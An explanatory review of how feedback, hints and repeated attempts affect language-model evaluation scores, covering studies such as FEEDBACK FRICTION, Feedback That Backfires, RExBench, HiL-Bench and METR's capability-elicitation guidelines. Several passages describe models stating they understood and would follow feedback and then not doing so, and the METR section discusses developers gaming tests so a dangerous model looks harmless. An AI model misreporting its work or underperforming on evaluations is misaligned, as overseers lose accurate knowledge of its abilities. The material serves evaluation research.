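Feedback also depends on the checker finding a fault. Ray and Goyal tried their method on 15 programming problems in which the agent could see the result of one test. Qwen's first program passed that test every time, so it never received any version of the feedback. One program later failed a hidden test, and every condition scored 14.

### How much history to keep

In long runs, evaluators often replace the earlier attempts with a summary to keep the prompt short. Yen and colleagues compared runs with the full history to runs with a summary, keeping the model, task, feedback and number of attempts the same. Summaries lowered the success rate by 14.4 points on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, by 7.2 on a benchmark of research reports and by 6.1 on DKR. On instruction following and coding, the change was less than two points in either direction. The HealthBench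 result comes from only two models.

*Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* reports a similar loss. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received its own critiques and kept either its full history or a version condensed by one of two memory systems. The full history gave the best score in all six comparisons. On AIME, for example, the model scored 60.0% with the full history and 50.0% and 56.7% with the condensed versions, differences of only three questions and one question.

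Verma found the opposite with small coding models, which did better when they could not see their failed programs at all. The two findings are compatible if history hurts by giving the model its old answers to copy but helps by preserving the details of earlier feedback. Those details matter most when an answer has to satisfy many requirements, because a summary can easily leave one out.

Even with its history intact, a model may fix one fault and create another. In the podcast task, GPT-5.2 failed four requirements on its first attempt, then three, two and one. On its fifth attempt, it fixed the remaining one but failed a requirement it had met on the previous two. Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 label 842 revisions from four benchmarks. Claude judged that 44% addressed all of the feedback, 34% some of it and 22% none. Many revisions that addressed all of the feedback still failed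 because they broke something that had worked, especially in DKR and instruction following.

### Gains from samples and gains from feedback

Yen and colleagues found almost no relationship between gains from extra samples and gains from feedback across 26 combinations of model and benchmark, not including coding. Scores within five independent attempts and within five attempts with feedback had a rank correlation of 0.68, partly because both include the first attempt. When they compared only what the later four attempts added, the correlation was −0.08. This suggests that an evaluator can't run only the cheaper test and use it to estimate the other result.

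The 95% interval for that figure runs from −0.47 to 0.31, so a moderate relationship in either direction is still possible. Extra samples added nothing in 11 of the 26 cases, which leaves little variation to correlate. On the instruction-following benchmark, feedback raised four of the seven models to 100%, so the size of their gains depended only on their starting scores. The result doesn't support predicting one gain from the other, but it doesn't prove that the two abilities are unrelated.

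On the coding benchmark HumanEval Pro, the four models' pass@5 scores were within 11 points of one another, and Gemini 3 Flash scored lowest. When the models could see failed tests, their scores were up to 52 points apart, and Gemini came second. On instruction following, the gap between the best and worst models shrank with feedback, from 33 points to 7. Comparing models on independent attempts can therefore exaggerate or hide how much they differ once they receive feedback.

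The number of attempts allowed can also change how models rank. On DKR with informed critics, Gemini 3 Flash made 86% of its total gain on the first retry, while Opus 4.7 improved more gradually. After two attempts, Gemini had solved 23% of the tasks and Opus 17%, but after five, Opus led by 50% to 27%. The two models had different critics, so these results don't compare them fairly, but they show how an evaluator who stopped after one retry could badly underestimate a model.

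Yen and colleagues also simulated a developer who uses ten coding tasks to choose among the four models, then gives the chosen one new tasks with failed tests as feedback. On HumanEval Pro, choosing by pass@5 led to an average success rate of 70.8%, compared with 96.8% when choosing by three attempts with feedback. The test with feedback also cost less, at $0.81 instead of $1.02, because runs ended sooner when the models succeeded. The advantage depends on testing with the same feedback the model will get in use. A developer whose users can only report that a program doesn't work would need to test with bare verdicts, under which Gemini 3 Flash solved 33% of these tasks instead of 89%.

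## When feedback is ignored or makes results worse

A model that fails after a hint may still have the ability the task requires. To benefit from the hint, it has to discard its first answer, work out what the hint implies and make the change without introducing errors elsewhere. If it fails at any of these steps, it can get the same final score as a model with no knowledge of the subject.

### Feedback from a writer with the answer

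*FEEDBACK FRICTION* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much models improve when the feedback is close to ideal. A solver model answered a question. If the answer was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full worked solution, explained what had gone wrong and how to proceed. A filter masked the final answer wherever the explanation revealed it. The solver then tried again, with all its earlier answers and the feedback in view, for up to ten rounds.

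The solvers were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The nine tasks covered competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), trivia (TriviaQA and PopQA), general knowledge and science (MMLU, MMLU Pro and GPQA), and five-digit multiplication in base 10 and base 16. Jiang and colleagues also estimated a target score for each task, which a solver would reach if it used all the sound feedback.

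Scores rose quickly over the first two to four rounds, then levelled off below the target. Even the best solvers finished 15% to 25% short on AIME and 3% to 8% short on GPQA. Both Claude models became almost perfect at ordinary multiplication, but no model passed 20% in base 16. The masking for that task hid the final sum but left the intermediate products visible, so the solvers may simply have been bad at adding in base 16.

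The explanations in the feedback did help. After ten rounds, Llama 4 Maverick scored 73.3% on AIME with them, compared with about 47% when it was told only that its answers were wrong. On GPQA, it scored 96.5% with explanations and about 86% without them.

The 86% is surprisingly low, because a solver could reach 100% on these four-option questions just by ruling out rejected answers. Maverick must have kept choosing options it had already tried, and Jiang and colleagues saw models stay with one or two options for many rounds. The models in *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement*, several of them newer, came close to 100% when told whether each answer was right, so not all models keep repeating rejected answers.

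Jiang and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini read the records of questions that the Claude models never solved, to find out whether the solvers or the feedback were at fault. On four benchmarks, it attributed between 63% and 100% of these failures to a solver that did not follow sound feedback, and most of the rest to faulty feedback. Two people labelled a sample and agreed with o4-mini 96% of the time. But a record doesn't always show why a solver failed to follow feedback, because a solver that understands the feedback but can't carry it out looks much like one that ignores it.

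Some of the feedback also gave little help. In one MMLU example, Llama 4 Scout answered that wheat began the Third Agricultural Revolution. GPT-4.1 mini advised it to find out which cereal had first shown dramatic gains in yield, but offered no fact that pointed to another crop. Scout answered wheat again. Jiang and colleagues present this as resistance to feedback, although Scout could learn little more from the message than that its answer was wrong.

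### What explains the resistance

Jiang and colleagues found no consistent link between resistance to feedback and three possible causes. Llama 3.3 was no more resistant on PopQA questions about well-known subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Longer calculations did not make Scout more resistant either, since it improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit. A fixed set of hard or defective questions also did not account for most of the failures. At least one of the three Llama models failed on 29 GPQA questions, but all three failed on only two of them. The overlap was larger on AIME, where all three failed on five of the 14 questions that at least one failed.

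An earlier version of the paper also ruled out overconfidence as an explanation, but the published version finds that confidence does predict resistance to feedback. Jiang and colleagues gave a model the question, its previous answer and the feedback, then sampled 50 new answers. The model corrected almost none of its mistakes over the following rounds when nearly all 50 answers agreed, but corrected 40% to 80% when they varied widely. The finding is partly circular, because a model that repeats its answer 50 times after seeing the feedback is already resisting it.

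When asked, the models said more than 95% of the time that they understood the feedback, and more than 96% of the time that they would update their view, but they often then gave another wrong answer.

### Small models that copy their own errors

A record of a failure can also make the same failure more likely. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found this in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The models had to call tools in a simulated office, for example to find a contact or write a file. Gumaan broke a correct call, for example by removing a required argument, and recorded it in the transcript with the error message. Gumaan then compared how likely the model was to write that exact broken call before and after the failure appeared in the transcript.

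In the table, the chance of repeating the failed call is that call's share of the probability among four candidate calls, one of which is correct. The last column gives the share of cases in which the model repeated the failed call word for word under *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most probable next piece of text.

| Model | Chance before the failure | Chance after it | Exact repeats after it |
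|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 14% | 88% | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 12% | 75% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1% | 60% | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 30% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1% | 25% | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 5% | 48% | 27% |

On average, exact repeats rose from 0% to 19%, but nearly all of them came from the SmolLM2 family. The starting figure was zero because no model would have written any of the failed calls unprompted. Gumaan constructed the calls so that every model would face the same ones, so the models that repeated them were copying a mistake somebody else had put in their transcript.

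The failed call could have become more likely because its text was now there to copy, or because the models misread the error. To separate these effects, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral acknowledgement, such as "Call recorded", which does not reveal whether the call worked. The effect on the log-probability of writing the call again then splits into two parts:

copying = log P(call | neutral reply) − log P(call | no attempt)

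meaning = log P(call | error message) − log P(call | neutral reply)

For SmolLM2-1.7B, copying added 11.7 to the failed call's log-probability, and the error message added another 2.2. If the models had used the error to avoid the call, the message would have lowered the log-probability. Across the six models, copying accounted for 83% of the increase. The correct call also became more likely, because it shares most of its text with the failed one, but its log-probability rose by only 4.3 on average, compared with 17.4 for the failed call.

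In a second test, three of the models saw a faulty Python program and the interpreter's real error output. The error output did make them slightly less likely to repeat the program, so they could make some use of it, but the effect of copying was typically about 60 times as large.

In tests on two of the models, Gumaan tried an error message that named the argument the model should have used, and an instruction not to repeat failed calls. Neither measurably changed the chance of a repeat. Replacing the failed call with a short description of the error, or just a note that an attempt had failed, removed most of the effect.

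Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 tasks. With the usual transcript, 31% of its failed actions were exact repeats of earlier failures. When the software deleted each failure so the model could start afresh, the figure rose to 80%. Under greedy decoding, the same prompt produces the same call. Verma's coding models did well with fresh attempts because those attempts varied. A control that uses fresh attempts therefore needs some randomness, or it will contain one attempt repeated several times.

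These results may not apply to larger models. In each model family that Gumaan tested at more than one size, the effect was weaker in the larger models. In the Seq@K experiments, Sonnet 4.6 never resubmitted an unchanged program, but Qwen3 Coder Flash did so in almost half its retries.

### Warnings that derail a run

Feedback can also arrive while an agent is still working, before the outcome is known. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic model to predict failure from an agent's latest step. The critic rated a step from a failed run as riskier than one from a successful run 94% of the time. When the critic predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or let it stand and added a warning, up to three times per run.

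On the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 solved 64.0% of the tasks without the critic and between 35% and 39% with it. Qwen-3-8B fell from 57.0% to between 50% and 55%, and GLM-4.7 lost at most about four points. Like an "Are you sure?" challenge, a warning from the critic can rescue a failing run or ruin a successful one. Qwen had few successes to lose on ALFWorld, where it solved only 5.8% of tasks by itself, and warnings raised its score to 8.6%.

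All the harm on HotpotQA came from runs in which the critic interrupted the agent in the first two steps, when it was about to answer correctly. In one run, Qwen immediately knew which star of the television series *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The critic interrupted, Qwen started searching, and after two more interruptions it ran out of steps without answering. For MiniMax, the share of runs that ended with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%, which means many of its failures can't be used to judge whether it knew the answer.

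Vasudev and colleagues also varied the message. Qwen scored 57.0% without a critic and 49.7% with the standard warning, which said only that the critic expected a failure and asked the agent to reconsider. It scored 54.0% with a longer message that the agent's own model had written about the task and the suspect action, and 52.0% with the text removed. That last score was five points below the one without a critic, even though a warning with no text should change nothing, since the action stands either way. The three scores with a warning differ by at most 4.3 points, and the study could reliably detect only differences of about five points or more, so the content of the message made no clear difference for Qwen.

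MiniMax did much worse with the longer message, scoring 24.7% compared with 36.7% with the standard warning. The template in the paper begins with "STOP", gives the predicted probability of failure and asks for a different approach, so the messages may have done harm because they were more forceful, not because they were more detailed. An evaluator who reported only the 24.7% score would understate MiniMax's unaided ability by 39 points.

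Better timing would have helped only a little. Vasudev and colleagues estimated that undoing actions only in runs that would otherwise have failed would have gained 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and using a perfect checker to keep the better result would have helped more than perfectly timed interruptions, with gains of 7 to 11 points.

### Research agents that received good criticism

Much stronger models can also fail to make good use of criticism. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls and additional computing power for experiments. It could get reviews of its drafts from a separate copy of the model and from outside AI reviewing tools. The researchers who wrote the original papers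 graded the results and rejected both.

The AI reviewers had found many of the same faults as the human experts. One expert complained that the personality traits in an experiment "appear hand-picked", and the agent's own reviewer had said the same. In the other project, the agent had tried a few ways of detecting a change in data and concluded that no method could work. The expert called this "a huge leap", and the agent's reviewer had pointed out that six failed statistics did not establish it.

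In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly answered serious objections by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, though they sometimes ran new experiments, one of which overturned a paper's main claim. Neither agent started again with a new approach, although each used less than half of its budget for model calls. The agent on the data project had tried and abandoned six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before its original deadline.

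The reviews were partly to blame because they listed the most damaging faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. Both agents also relied too heavily on an outside tool that recommended accepting early drafts. The repeated rejections may have carried little information, since Kirgis and colleagues had no good paper to test whether the reviewer rejected everything.

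The coauthors disagree about the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, others an inability to let go of an early conclusion. In a further run on the data project, GPT-5.6 Sol also failed to produce a new contribution, but it spent most of its money before it began writing and had little left for revisions. Kirgis and colleagues did not compare agents with and without reviews, so the reviews may have improved the papers somewhat without making them good enough.

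### What a low assisted score can mean

Using feedback is itself an ability, so a model can score low after a hint because it ignored the hint or because it followed the hint and still failed. Suppose one model follows a hint a quarter of the time and succeeds in 80% of those cases, while another always follows it but succeeds only 20% of the time. If neither can solve the task without the hint, both score 20%. The first model has most of the skill the task needs, and it might succeed four times as often if someone rephrased the hint or a scaffold made the model act on it. The second would need to get better at the task.

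The purpose of the test determines which explanation matters. An employer whose agent will work from reviewers' comments should count poor use of feedback against the agent. A safety evaluator who wants to know the most a model could do with help should not treat 20% as the first model's limit, because later training or a better scaffold could remove the obstacle.

One way to investigate is to stop the model from repeating failed answers. Jiang and colleagues had two Llama models generate 25 answers in each round, discarded any that had already failed, and picked one of the rest at random. Scores rose, including on AIME, where guessing rarely works, so repetition had been keeping the models from solving some problems they were able to solve. The scores still fell short of the targets.

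By contrast, when software blocked Gumaan's small Qwen model from writing a failed call again, exact repeats, which had been wasting its attempts, fell from 31% of failed actions to 8%, but the share of tasks it solved stayed at 42%. In one task, it kept the same faulty call and attached pieces of the error message to it.

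## Benchmarks that give hints on purpose

Two agents can both score zero on a task even though one lacked a single fact and the other had no idea where to start. An evaluator can tell them apart by giving a small hint after the first failure, a larger one after the next, and so on until the agent succeeds. The number of hints an agent needs roughly measures how far it was from succeeding alone, and it can show progress from one model to the next even when all of them would fail without help.

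The idea comes from *dynamic assessment* in education. In the 1930s the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued that testers should find out what children can do with help as well as alone, because two children with the same unaided score may differ greatly in how much they improve with help. In the 1980s the American psychologists Ann Brown and Joseph Campione developed *graduated prompting*, in which the tester works through a fixed list of hints, from general to specific, and counts how many the child needs.

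### Research code with two levels of hints

*RExBench* (Edwards, Lee et al., 2025) tests whether agents can extend published AI research. For each of 12 tasks, the agent gets a paper, its code and an expert's instructions for a new experiment. In one task, the agent must repeat a study of whether language models can learn invented words from a definition, but using real words with new meanings. The benchmark runs the agent's code and compares the results with those from the expert's solution.

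The first level of hints helps the agent find things, for example by naming the file to edit. The second level adds a step-by-step breakdown of the expert's solution. Edwards and colleagues ran each task five times at each level, always from the start, so agents had the same number of attempts with or without hints. The table gives the percentage of the 60 runs that succeeded with OpenHands, a scaffold that lets a model explore the code and edit it over many turns.

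| Model | No hints | Location hints | Location hints and steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 42 | 62 | 50 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 33 | 43 | 43 |
| GPT-5 | 27 | 37 | 43 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27 | 40 | 35 |
| o4-mini | 8 | 22 | 13 |
| o1 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Location hints helped every model except DeepSeek-R1. Four of the seven models did worse with step-by-step hints than with location hints alone, although Edwards and colleagues had expected the step-by-step hints to help much more. There were only 12 tasks, so some of those drops may be noise.

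At least one drop has a clear cause. On a task about the board game Othello, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in all five runs without hints and in all five with location hints, but in none with the steps. The steps called for a particular helper function, which the model couldn't use correctly; without the steps, it had written its own. Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded every time with the same steps, so the hint was sound. A detailed hint describes one route to the solution, and following it may hurt an agent that would otherwise have taken another.

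The hint count also depends on how success is defined. If an agent has to succeed in at least three of five runs, Claude 4.5 Opus could do five of the tasks without hints, three more with location hints and one more with the steps. It couldn't do the other three at any hint level. If one success in five runs is enough, it could do eight without hints and two more with location hints, but not the other two. More attempts make the agent look closer to success, just as they raise pass@k.

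An evaluator also cannot save time by starting with the fullest hint. On a task called Entity Tracking, Opus failed all five runs without hints, succeeded in all five with location hints, and failed all five with the fullest hint, which gave the steps. An evaluator who tried only that hint would have concluded that Opus could not do the task even with help.

No agent solved either of two tasks in any run, even with the steps, though the experts had working solutions. On one of them, which repeats a study of reasoning with a different model, GPT-5's code ran without errors in 14 of 15 runs in OpenHands but never produced the right numbers. The agents couldn't notice this because Edwards and colleagues had stopped them from running Python. The researchers also examined programs from the two best agents that ran but gave wrong results, and judged 16 of 24 errors easy to fix. Letting the agents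 run their code might have helped more than another hint.

The effect of hints also depends on the scaffold. In aider, a simpler scaffold that gave the model only two turns, Opus succeeded in 23% of runs without hints, 13% with location hints and 22% with the steps. Location hints therefore lowered its success rate by 10 points in aider, although they raised it by 20 points in the other scaffold.

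### An interviewer that has seen the solution

RExBench gives every agent the same hints, whatever mistake it has made. In *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues instead fit the hints to the mistake. A second language model, acting as an interviewer, receives a reference solution, the agent's program and any error messages, and writes a hint. The agent then submits a complete new program. This repeats until the interviewer finds that the program meets every requirement or the rounds run out.

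The 55 tasks come from DevAI, a benchmark of data science and machine-learning projects. Each task has a list of requirements and a graph of which ones depend on which. For example, one task asks for a program that classifies the sentiment of tweets. It has to load a dataset, clean the text, turn the words into numbers, train a classifier and save its accuracy. The program gets credit for a requirement only if it also meets the prerequisites:

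score = (1/m) × Σ g(r) × p(r)

Here m is the number of requirements, g(r) is 1 if the program meets requirement r and 0 otherwise, and p(r) is 1 if it meets all of r's prerequisites and 0 otherwise. A program that can't load the tweets gets no credit for cleaning them or training the classifier, even if its code for those steps is correct.

The interviewer is instructed to deal with prerequisites first. This lets an evaluator see what the agent can do beyond the point where it got stuck, which an ordinary test can't show. It also makes the size of a gain a poor measure of the size of the hint, because one line about loading the data may get the agent credit for several requirements it had already handled correctly.

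The table gives the average percentage of requirements met, with GPT-4.1 mini as the interviewer.

| Model | First program | After hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35.5 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.8 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.0 | 45.6 |
| o3-mini | 55.8 | 56.7 |
| o4-mini | 50.6 | 58.9 |

Rontogiannis and colleagues conclude that tests with a single attempt "severely underestimate" what models can do. These scores give that claim little support, since the largest gain is about 8 points and two of the five models did worse after the hints. The study also didn't test models revising their programs without hints, so the gains may come partly from the extra attempts.

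The losses are easier to explain, since the final score depends on the last program and a model that breaks working code loses credit for it. GPT-3.5 had trouble returning a complete program each time and keeping earlier corrections, so its 6.6% result is weak evidence of how well it understood the hints.

Much of the improvement came from help with data. All the models improved most on requirements involving datasets and the software environment, and the interviewer had instructions to supply the reference solution's code for downloading the dataset. A programmer who doesn't know where a file is stored would look it up, so this help partly replaced a search that the models couldn't do.

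The hints also varied widely in strength. The interviewer was supposed to raise one problem at a time, starting with the smallest useful hint, becoming more explicit if the mistake persisted, and finally showing code from the reference solution. But in one hint it gave o3-mini the function, dataset and configuration to use, which is nearly the whole line of code. In another, it told GPT-4o mini to change its download code, its image processing and the last layer of its model all at once. Counting hints would give either of these the same weight as a reminder to check a column name.

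Experts gave a sample of 100 hints by GPT-4.1 mini an average of 4.32 out of 5 for usefulness and brevity. Hints by GPT-4o mini, the weaker interviewer, averaged 3.48, and most models gained little from them. An agent's assisted score therefore depends partly on the interviewer, so laboratories that use different interviewers can't compare their results directly.

### From no hints to nearly the whole solution

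*HintMR* (Hossain, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested small open-weight models on mathematics problems, mostly from competitions, with either no hints or a full ordered set. GPT-5.2 wrote the hints with access to a worked solution, and people checked them. Each hint led to the next step without revealing the final answer. The model being tested received one hint at a time and extended its working after each. Olympiad-style problems from NuminaMath had an average of eight hints each, and AIME 2024 problems had an average of 12.

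The table shows the percentage of problems solved by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The middle column shows the results of a majority vote over eight independent answers.

| Problems | No hints | Vote over eight answers | All hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath (75) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 69.3 |
| MATH-500 sample (74) | 64.9 | 70.3 | 82.4 |
| AIME 2024 (29) | 20.7 | 20.7 | 69.0 |
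| AIME 2025 (15) | 13.3 | 13.3 | 20.0 |

The vote is a useful control that most hint studies lack. It shows that a user without an answer key could not have matched the hints by sampling eight answers. The vote doesn't measure how often at least one of the eight was correct, so the hints' lead over pass@8 may be smaller.

The unaided scores may also be too low. Answers without hints averaged about 900 tokens (pieces of words), which is very short for a reasoning model on a hard competition problem. In one example, the model kept writing that it was stuck. Breaking the problem into a dozen steps may have helped partly because it made the model do more work in a sensible order, regardless of what the hints contained.

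AIME 2025 gives some evidence that the content of the hints mattered. GPT-5.2 had only the final answers when it wrote hints for those problems, and the hints helped the model solve one more problem out of 15. On AIME 2024, where GPT-5.2 had the full solutions, the hints more than tripled the score. The comparison is weak because the problems differ and there are few of them, but it suggests that a hint writer needs the full solution as well as the final answer.

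Whether hints helped or hurt also depended on which model wrote them. Without hints, another small model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solved 35 of the 75 NuminaMath problems. With GPT-5.2's hints, it solved 59. With hints from a small model not trained to write them, it solved only 27. After Hossain and colleagues trained that small model on GPT-5.2's hints for other problems, its hints raised the score to 44.

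The score of 59 measures assisted success, because GPT-5.2's hints carried information from the solutions. The trained hint writer never saw the solutions to the test problems. If the scaffold always includes that hint writer, the two small models form one system, and 44 is that system's unaided score.

Giving a model all the hints also doesn't show how few it needed. A dozen hints that each lead to the next step are close to a worked solution with the calculations left out. A model that succeeds with all of them has shown that it can carry out the steps, but it may have been unable to find any of them on its own.

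### Problems with counting hints

Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises published in 2024, divides each exercise into *subtasks*, which are questions that lead the agent towards the final answer. The agent can also attempt the exercise without them. Every agent gets the same subtasks, and an evaluator can use them to give partial credit. But an agent given the question "Which file contains the administrator's password?" learns that there is such a file and that it should look for it. Answering a series of such questions shows that the agent can carry out a plan of attack, but is much weaker evidence that it could have made the plan.

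The order of the hints can matter as much as their number. Suppose the only hard step in a proof is choosing the right quantity to track. A weak agent may finish after one hint if that hint names the quantity, while a much stronger agent may need four if the first three cover routine algebra. The count then reflects the order the hint writer chose. Van Adrichem and colleagues' scale at least avoids treating all hints as equal, because it measures a hint by the number of attempts it replaces.

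A hint writer who knows the answer may also misjudge how much a hint gives away. "Consider the remainder after dividing by 7" looks like a small hint to someone who has seen the solution, but it may remove nearly all of the search. Even a single number can help, as the length of the shortest solution may have in the 8-puzzle.

Each hint given after a failure also gives the agent another attempt. Suppose an agent solves a task in 20% of its attempts and ignores every hint. If it gets one attempt without a hint and another after each of three hints, it has a 59% chance of succeeding at some point. About two thirds of those successes would follow a hint that had done nothing. RExBench avoids this problem by starting a fresh run at every hint level, but the interviewer's rounds are still subject to it.

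And some agents fail to use correct feedback, so a high hint count may reflect that weakness rather than distance from the solution.

### Hints and missing information

A hint saves the agent work that it could have done with the materials it had. For example, one of RExBench's location hints gives the ID number of a special token, which the agent could have found in its files. Other messages supply information that the agent could not have worked out, because the task left it out. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a database question about "quick pit stops" in motor racing. Nothing in the task defines how quick a stop must be, so telling the agent the limit completes the question.

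Treating information that was missing from the task as a hint makes an agent look more dependent than it is. An evaluator can also make the opposite mistake by deciding, after an agent fails, that the task was unclear, then adding the key idea to the instructions and reporting the next run as unaided.

HiL-Bench, from Scale AI, tests whether agents notice what is missing. Elfeki and colleagues took 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing SQL database queries. People then removed information, made it ambiguous or added a contradiction, with three to five such *blockers* in each task. The agent has a tool for asking a simulated colleague questions. The colleague supplies the information if a question targets a blocker, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

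The benchmark uses two automatic checks to confirm that the blockers matter. Without the tool, models must solve a task no more than 5% of the time. With all the missing information supplied, at least one model must do well. These checks are useful, but they can't distinguish missing information from a strong hint. A hard mathematics problem would pass both if models almost always failed it alone and usually solved it after learning the key idea. The benchmark's other rules make the distinction by requiring that the agent can't infer the answer from its materials or find it by guessing. Human reviewers have to judge whether a blocker meets those rules.

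Elfeki and colleagues compared how well each model did when it had all the information and when it had to ask. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved at least once in three runs.

| Model | SQL, all information | SQL, must ask | Software, all information | Software, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
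| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 |

The scores with all the information better estimate whether a model can write the code or the query. The lower scores also measure whether it notices the gaps and asks about them. Opus 4.6 often recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway, while the GPT models usually acted on a wrong assumption without asking.

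Part of the drop occurs because an agent has to resolve every blocker to solve a task, so it can find most of the missing information and still fail most tasks. On the SQL tasks, Opus found 61% of the blockers. If it had found each one independently, it would have found all four in a typical task 14% of the time in one run, and 36% of the time in at least one of three runs. The second figure is close to the 39.3% it scored.

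To discourage agents from asking about everything, the benchmark also scores the questions. *Precision* is the share of questions that target a blocker, and *recall* is the share of blockers that the agent asks about. Their harmonic mean is the Ask-F1 score:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, so it scores 14.5%. Penalizing extra questions suits a workplace, where they take up a colleague's time. An evaluator who wants to know only whether the agent could do the task might allow unlimited questions.

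Models also seem able to quickly learn to ask good questions. Elfeki and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with rewards for relevant questions, and its success rate within three runs on new SQL tasks rose from 4% to 21%. Training on SQL also improved its results on software tasks. The test had only 30 tasks of each kind, but the gain is a reason not to treat a low score on incomplete tasks as a fixed limit.

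Newer models have already far surpassed the first results. On the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Meta's Muse Wonder led in early December 2026 with a score of 79.67, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33. Opus 4.6 had 38.33 and GPT-5.4 had 9.67. The leaderboard score for Opus is higher than the 24% of all tasks it solved in the original tests, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. But the ranking leaves little doubt that the best agents have become much better at finding information missing from a task.

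## Which help evaluators allow when they elicit capability

Evaluators who want to know the most a model can do have to decide which of its failures to fix. A formatting slip can hide a dangerous ability if they fix none, but fixing every failure would mean doing the task themselves. In March 2024, METR proposed a rule that sorts failures by how easy they are to fix and how widely the fix would work.

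Evaluators who follow the rule use two sets of tasks, a development set for improving the agent and a test set for scoring it. They first train the model to follow instructions and use tools, and they give it the best scaffold available. METR divides the remaining failures into three groups.

- *Spurious failures* reveal little about the model's ability, and one easy fix would work on almost any kind of task. The model may refuse on ethical grounds, for example, or a bug may cut off its instructions. Evaluators should repair these even on the test set. They can fix the fault and run the task again, patch the mistake and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success.
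- *Real failures* have no obvious fix. The model may misunderstand a difficult technical concept or lose track of its goal. Evaluators should try to reduce such failures on the development set, but must let them stand on the test set.
- *Tradeoffs* have an easy fix for one task that could do harm on another. An agent that checks every step may run out of budget, but telling it to check less could cause mistakes elsewhere. Evaluators may repair tradeoffs during the test, or they can fix the main ones on the development set and let the rest stand.

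Counting a run as a success is the most generous repair, because it assumes the agent would have got everything right after the point where it stopped.

### One piece of text for every task

METR applies the same idea to failures caused by missing knowledge. Such a failure is spurious if evaluators could prevent it by adding the same text to every task's prompt, such as the current date or an explanation of the tools. It is real if the agent lacks a fact, hint or piece of advice that only a particular task requires. The table shows how the guidelines apply to five prompts.

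| Prompt | Failure it repairs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Check your answer before you submit it" | Spurious | The reminder could go in every prompt |
| "You have budget left, so continue" | Spurious | Giving up early is a general bad habit |
| "Do the arithmetic in code" | Tradeoff | The best tool depends on the task |
| "Try a different approach" | Tradeoff | Some agents switch too soon, others too late |
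| "Use induction on the number of vertices" | Real | The advice fits one problem |

In METR's example of a missing check, the agent has plenty of budget left and can usually test its work. In the self-correction studies, asking a model to check an answer it could only reread often lowered its score, so a reminder to check is closer to a tradeoff for such a model.

The test works because text that is the same for every task can't identify what a particular task needs. Suppose an evaluator puts a list of 32 proof methods in every prompt. The agent still has to choose among them, and if all 32 seem equally likely to be right, identifying the right one takes 5 bits of information. A hint that names the method supplies those 5 bits.

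Evaluators should apply the test to both a message's wording and the rule for sending it. "Check your answer" passes if it appears in every prompt, but fails if the evaluator sends it only after wrong answers, because it then also reveals that the answer was wrong.

One of METR's exceptions could allow evaluators to give hints. Under the guidelines, evaluators may fix a task if human test-takers relied on information that the agent couldn't get, because this counts as a bug in the task. Such information might narrow the range of possible solutions, as a hint does. If an evaluator decides after the agent fails that the key idea was information of this kind, they can wrongly treat a real failure as a bug in the task.

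METR's further check is that an attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct a spurious lapse in the agent's behaviour. If only an expert can see what went wrong, the correction probably contains some of the expert's knowledge. The lapse should also recur, mostly in the same direction, as when a model always assumes that tasks are easier than they are.

In the guidelines, METR also asks evaluators to explain every failed run in writing, so that an outsider can compare the explanations with the transcripts. If excluding or repeating runs lowers the total score significantly, METR treats this as evidence that someone is gaming the test. This check protects against a developer who wants a dangerous model to look harmless. An evaluator who wants a striking result has an incentive to raise the score instead, by calling real failures spurious.

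When METR published the guidelines, it had not run a full evaluation using the method or confirmed by experiment that the three groups behave differently. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

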